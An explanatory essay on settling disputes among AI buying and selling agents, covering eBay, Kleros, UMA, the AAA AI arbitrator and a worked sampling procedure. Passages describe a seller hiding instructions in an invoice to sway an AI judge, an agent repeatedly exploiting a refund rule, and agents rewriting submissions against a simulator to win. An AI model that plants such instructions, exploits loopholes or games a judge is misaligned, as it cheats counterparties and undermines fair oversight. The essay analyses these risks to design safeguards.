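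In most cases the software guided the buyer and seller to an agreement, so the 90% figure overstates how many rulings it made. But eBay confirmed in 2015 that algorithms decide some disputes outright, according to ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015). ChannelX considers simple questions suitable for algorithms, such as whether the buyer paid or the seller provided a tracking number. People still have to decide most of the intricate cases.

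eBay could enforce its decisions because for most of those years it owned PayPal, which carried the payments. It was less clearly independent, since it wrote the rules and earned a commission from sellers.

Fixed rules would suit the buyer with 600 orders an hour. If the carrier has not scanned a parcel within seven days, software can refund the $50 immediately, whatever the volume. The rule fails when the data are accurate but incomplete. A seller who posts an empty box has a valid tracking number, so the rule gives the buyer no refund. An agent that discovers this can exploit it thousands of times before anyone changes the rule.

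### Settling small differences once a month

Advertisers and websites each count how many times an advertisement appears, and their counts rarely match exactly, for instance because some visitors leave before the page finishes loading. Each display costs a fraction of a cent, too little to dispute individually, so the US industry's standard contract bases the bill on one side's count and calls for reconciliation only if the monthly totals differ by more than 10%. If a website counts 1,000,000 displays and the advertiser counts 960,000, the difference at $5 per thousand is $200, and the advertiser pays according to the agreed count without an investigation.

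The buyer could do something similar. It places 105,600 orders a month, or 352 with each of 300 sellers. Suppose one order in twenty contains a $2 error, as likely to favour one side as the other. Each seller then has about 18 errors, which mostly cancel out, so one payment of typically around $8 replaces 18 claims. If all 18 errors favour the seller, the buyer is owed about $36. The pattern is more important than the money, because chance would put all 18 errors on the same side only about once in 130,000 months.

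A tolerance also gives a dishonest party room to cheat. A website whose own count determines the bill can overstate that count by 9% every month without triggering a reconciliation. The advertiser should track the difference over many months as well as within each one. Monthly settlement does not stop a fault between settlements, so it also needs a circuit breaker.

### Jurors with money at stake

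Kleros recruits jurors who deposit its digital tokens. When a dispute arises, software picks a panel at random, favouring those with larger deposits. The jurors read the evidence and vote, and those in the minority lose some of their tokens to the majority. Kleros relies on the honest answer being the easiest one for strangers to agree on. But a juror who thinks the others will misread the evidence can expect to earn more by voting with them.

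Each appeal goes to a panel of twice as many jurors plus one, so a case that starts with 3 jurors can go to 7, then 15, then 31. This makes bribery expensive, but also the process itself. At $5 per vote, the first ruling would cost $15, and a case with three appeals would cost $280. The evidence and voting stages each last several days. This is plausible for a $5,000 software contract but not for a $50 order.

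Kleros can move money by itself only if the parties have already put that money under the control of a blockchain program. Otherwise, it needs a court to enforce its ruling. In 2021, a Mexican court enforced an award in a landlord's dispute after a human arbitrator had adopted the Kleros jurors' verdict.

UMA holds a vote only if somebody objects to an answer. One person posts an answer with a bond, and the answer stands unless someone else posts a bond to challenge it within a set period, often two hours. This makes undisputed questions quick and cheap to settle. If there is a challenge, holders of UMA's tokens vote over several days, with more tokens giving more votes.

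Somebody can also buy influence over the ruling. In March 2025 the betting site Polymarket used UMA to settle about $7 million of bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April. Ukraine had not agreed, but the vote came out as "yes". One token holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket told customers that the result contradicted its own guidance, but gave no refunds. The ruling was quick and enforceable, but it failed because the losers could not appeal or trust that the voters were independent.

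*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes that different agents write the rules, carry out the work and judge the results. Disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation that makes decisions through a blockchain. The separation is sensible, but Ruan works for a foundation with its own token. The paper illustrates the system only with a hypothetical case and leaves open when participants would accept such rulings as legitimate.

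### An AI drafts the award

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US non-profit that administers private disputes, launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025. The arbitrator handles only two-party construction disputes without witness hearings, and both parties must choose to use it (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

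According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a case goes through these steps:

1. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and each side corrects the summary.
2. The AI produces a timeline and a list of the main issues, on which both sides can comment.
3. The AI analyses each issue, and a human arbitrator reviews and edits the analysis.
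4. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed and issues it.

The parties can therefore check the AI's understanding of the case but not its reasoning, because they never see its analysis or draft. They depend on the arbitrator to catch bad reasoning in the draft, and automation bias makes the arbitrator less likely to do so.

There are few results so far. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports a projection by the American Arbitration Association (AAA) that a case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. The AAA now puts the time saving at only 20–25%, which would mean roughly 45 to 60 days, and the cost saving at 35–45%. It says these figures come from early results but does not give the number of cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the tool had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent.

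Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the AAA expects to eventually use the tool for consumer and employment disputes. Consent would mean less in those disputes, because a company could require it in a standard contract.

In August 2025, a sole arbitrator in Quebec dismissed a medical clinic's claim for 1,225,000 Canadian dollars against a health authority, within weeks of a half-day hearing. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that every legal authority in the award was fictitious. The arbitrator said he had written the reasoning himself, then asked an AI tool to add authorities and failed to check them. In April 2026, more than eight months after the ruling, a court concluded that he had improperly delegated his decision, annulled the award and told the parties to appoint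 a new arbitrator.

The judge allowed AI to assist an arbitrator but not to drive the decision, and an award might still be upheld if the AI's errors were peripheral. French law is stricter and allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator. A marketplace that lets software decide disputes alone might therefore be unable to have a court enforce the result as an arbitral award, and would then have to rely on its contracts and on money it already held.

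### How AI judges go wrong

An AI judge can be more consistent than people. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested this in 2025 by giving GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and largely ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges had tended to be swayed by sympathy for the defendant rather than by precedent. That rigidity is mostly an advantage in deciding whether a seller delivered 50 cartons, though it may be unwelcome in a criminal court.

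Different models can still disagree. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a 2026 study in which Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested ten models on questions about government rules. The models' refusal rates differed by up to 95.9 percentage points. The gap shrank to 21.9 points when ordinary software outside the models enforced rules about sources and about which questions to pass to a person. These figures are only suggestive, because the task was not to judge disputes and AI models had drafted the test questions. But they are a good reason for a marketplace to name the model and version in its rules, and to let ordinary software decide anything exact, such as whether a price was above a limit.

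Manipulation is a more serious problem, because a judge has to read documents from people who want to win. A seller could hide an instruction to rule in its favour in an invoice, much as dishonest businesses diverted payments in Microsoft's simulated market. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that their software sometimes made models more vulnerable to hidden instructions, because it presented every source in its registry as authoritative. An integrity check and one extra field in the model's response solved the problem in the affected cases. Ruan cites a 2025 benchmark in which combined attacks on AI agents succeeded 84.3% of the time. Those agents were not acting as judges, but similar models used as judges would presumably have similar weaknesses.

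A marketplace can reduce the risk by giving the AI judge only structured records, such as prices, quantities and times, and sending disputes that depend on free text to a person. A party can still tailor its arguments to the judge. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA, 2026) introduced a simulator that uses the same reasoning as its AI arbitrator to show one party how a case might turn out. Lawyers have long rehearsed arguments before mock juries, but an agent could rewrite a submission hundreds of times and keep the version that wins most often, unless the AAA limited the number of attempts.

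The judge may also share the errors of the agents it judges. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research by Panickssery and colleagues in which language models recognised their own writing and scored it higher than other models' writing. If the buyer's agent and the judge run on the same model, the buyer might gain an advantage that neither side intended. Using a different model for the judge would help, but the seller's agent might run on that model.

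Consistency makes a shared error more damaging. If human arbitrators decide 2,400 similar claims and make unrelated mistakes in 5% of them, they get 120 wrong, probably some in each side's favour. An AI judge that misreads the governing rule could get all 2,400 wrong in the same way, and comparing its rulings would not reveal the mistake.

### Judgment written in advance

A ruling is easiest to accept before anyone has shipped or paid for anything. This is the idea behind the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, the system that *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes. For the company that buys paper, it would work like this:

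1. The company registers its agent in an independent registry, which links the agent to an identified person or company that answers for it.
2. It writes the agent's mandate in a form that people and software can both read. A broad duty, such as "buy suitable paper", can stand beside an exact rule, such as "never order more than 100 cartons". The exact rule does not have to define "suitable". The company and its sellers can also sign shared terms that each side's software applies.
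3. Before each order, a program called a legal interlock checks it against the mandate and the shared terms. The program can allow the order, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward it to the system that keeps the agent's current legal record. The seller's program makes its own check.
4. Both programs sign a record of the result, and software compares the records afterwards. For certain orders, such as those above $10,000, the terms can require both programs to approve before the order goes through.

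The paper compares the responsible person to an investor who sets the prices for share trades in advance. Her later decisions on escalated orders could train another AI component, which could then refuse or narrow similar requests on its own. It could not permit anything the mandate forbids, so if it failed, the exact rules would still apply.

*Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges several limits of the system. The checks depend on how well they are drafted. A spending cap and a list of approved customers, for example, would not stop a seller's agent from misleading those customers about prices. Software finds disagreements between the two sides' checks only after the transaction, except for orders that need both programs' approval. The system cannot make a tired person evaluate an escalated order properly, and courts must still deal with harm to outsiders. Unregistered agents can still operate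 wherever counterparties accept them.

Nobody yet knows how much harm the architecture would prevent. Simulations comparing it with existing controls are under way at a supercomputing centre, and the results will appear in a separate paper. The design still needs a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks, including one in which a legal interlock forges its own records. Its simplest parts, a hard limit and a signed record, can be put in place before the rest is ready.

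### 2,400 underpriced orders

Suppose a seller's price feed fails and shows an old price for four hours. In that time, the seller's agent sells one carton to each of 2,400 buyers for $40 instead of $50. The seller wants the missing $10 from each order, or $24,000 in total. If a person earning $30 an hour spent 20 minutes on each claim, the work would take 800 hours and cost $24,000, the same as the amount in dispute.

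Under the marketplace's rules, a buyer owes the correct price if a technical fault made the price at least 15% too low, unless the seller had really offered a discount or the buyer has already resold the goods. An interlock with a rule against selling 15% below the previous day's average price would have stopped the first of the 2,400 orders, but an interlock without that rule would have allowed them all.

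Software first groups the claims. The signed logs show which orders used the faulty feed between one and five o'clock, so the seller can't add unrelated orders it regrets. One person then examines the feed's records and decides whether it failed, which might take two hours. The decision applies to every order in the group.

The marketplace then freezes $10 per order in the buyers' accounts. It does not freeze the $40 they have already paid or delay the goods, so an honest buyer can continue its business. The same afternoon, software applies the 15% rule and provisionally decides all 2,400 claims for the seller. The money stays frozen until the appeals end, so nobody has to recover a payment if the ruling changes.

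Next, people decide a random sample of 100 orders without seeing the provisional rulings, which takes about 33 hours. Suppose they rule for the buyer in ten. In nine of these, the seller had put the paper in a clearance sale at $40. In the other, a salesperson had promised the buyer a discount in writing. Software can look up the clearance sale, and it finds 207 more orders like the nine among the 2,300 that nobody examined. The marketplace releases the money for all 216 clearance orders.

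Written promises are harder to find automatically. One case in a sample of 100 suggests about 24 among the 2,400 orders, but the true number could plausibly range from almost none to about 130. The rest have to be found through appeals. If buyers appeal 120 orders, people need another 40 hours to decide those appeals. Altogether, the dispute would then take about 75 hours of human work and cost $2,250. The seller should pay because its feed failed.

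Agents could undo the saving by appealing every ruling automatically. To discourage this, the marketplace could charge $3 for an appeal and refund it to buyers who win. An appeal would then be worthwhile only if the buyer had more than about a 23% chance of winning $10. The marketplace could also require the buyer to identify something that distinguishes its order from the rest, such as the written promise. These rules would make random appeals lose money without putting buyers with good evidence at much risk.

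### Deciding claims that nobody has examined

A buyer can fairly object that it lost $10 because of what people found in other buyers' orders. US courts have taken this objection seriously. In 1998 an appeals court rejected a plan to try 160 of about 2,300 asbestos claims and use the results to set damages for the others. The Supreme Court criticised a similar approach as "Trial by Formula" in 2011. But in 1996 another appeals court accepted a sample of 137 out of 9,541 claims for torture and killings against the estate of Ferdinand Marcos, the former president of the Philippines.

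The objection is strongest when a forum applies the average to every case. Human reviewers found for the seller in 90% of the sampled cases, so the marketplace could charge every buyer $9. The seller would receive roughly the right total, but about 240 buyers would pay $9 they did not owe, and the rest would pay $1 too little. The procedure for the 2,400 orders avoids this by using the sample to find mistakes in the provisional rulings. Each buyer pays either $10 or nothing, for a reason that applies to its own order, and can have a person review that order.

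Some unfairness remains, because a buyer that never notices the ruling will not appeal. The marketplace can reduce it by requiring the seller to search its own messages for promised discounts before receiving any money. The marketplace could also examine more orders, but a full 20-minute review of each one would cost as much as the $10 at stake. If $5,000 were at stake in each order instead, the same review would cost 0.2% of the claim, and every buyer should get one.
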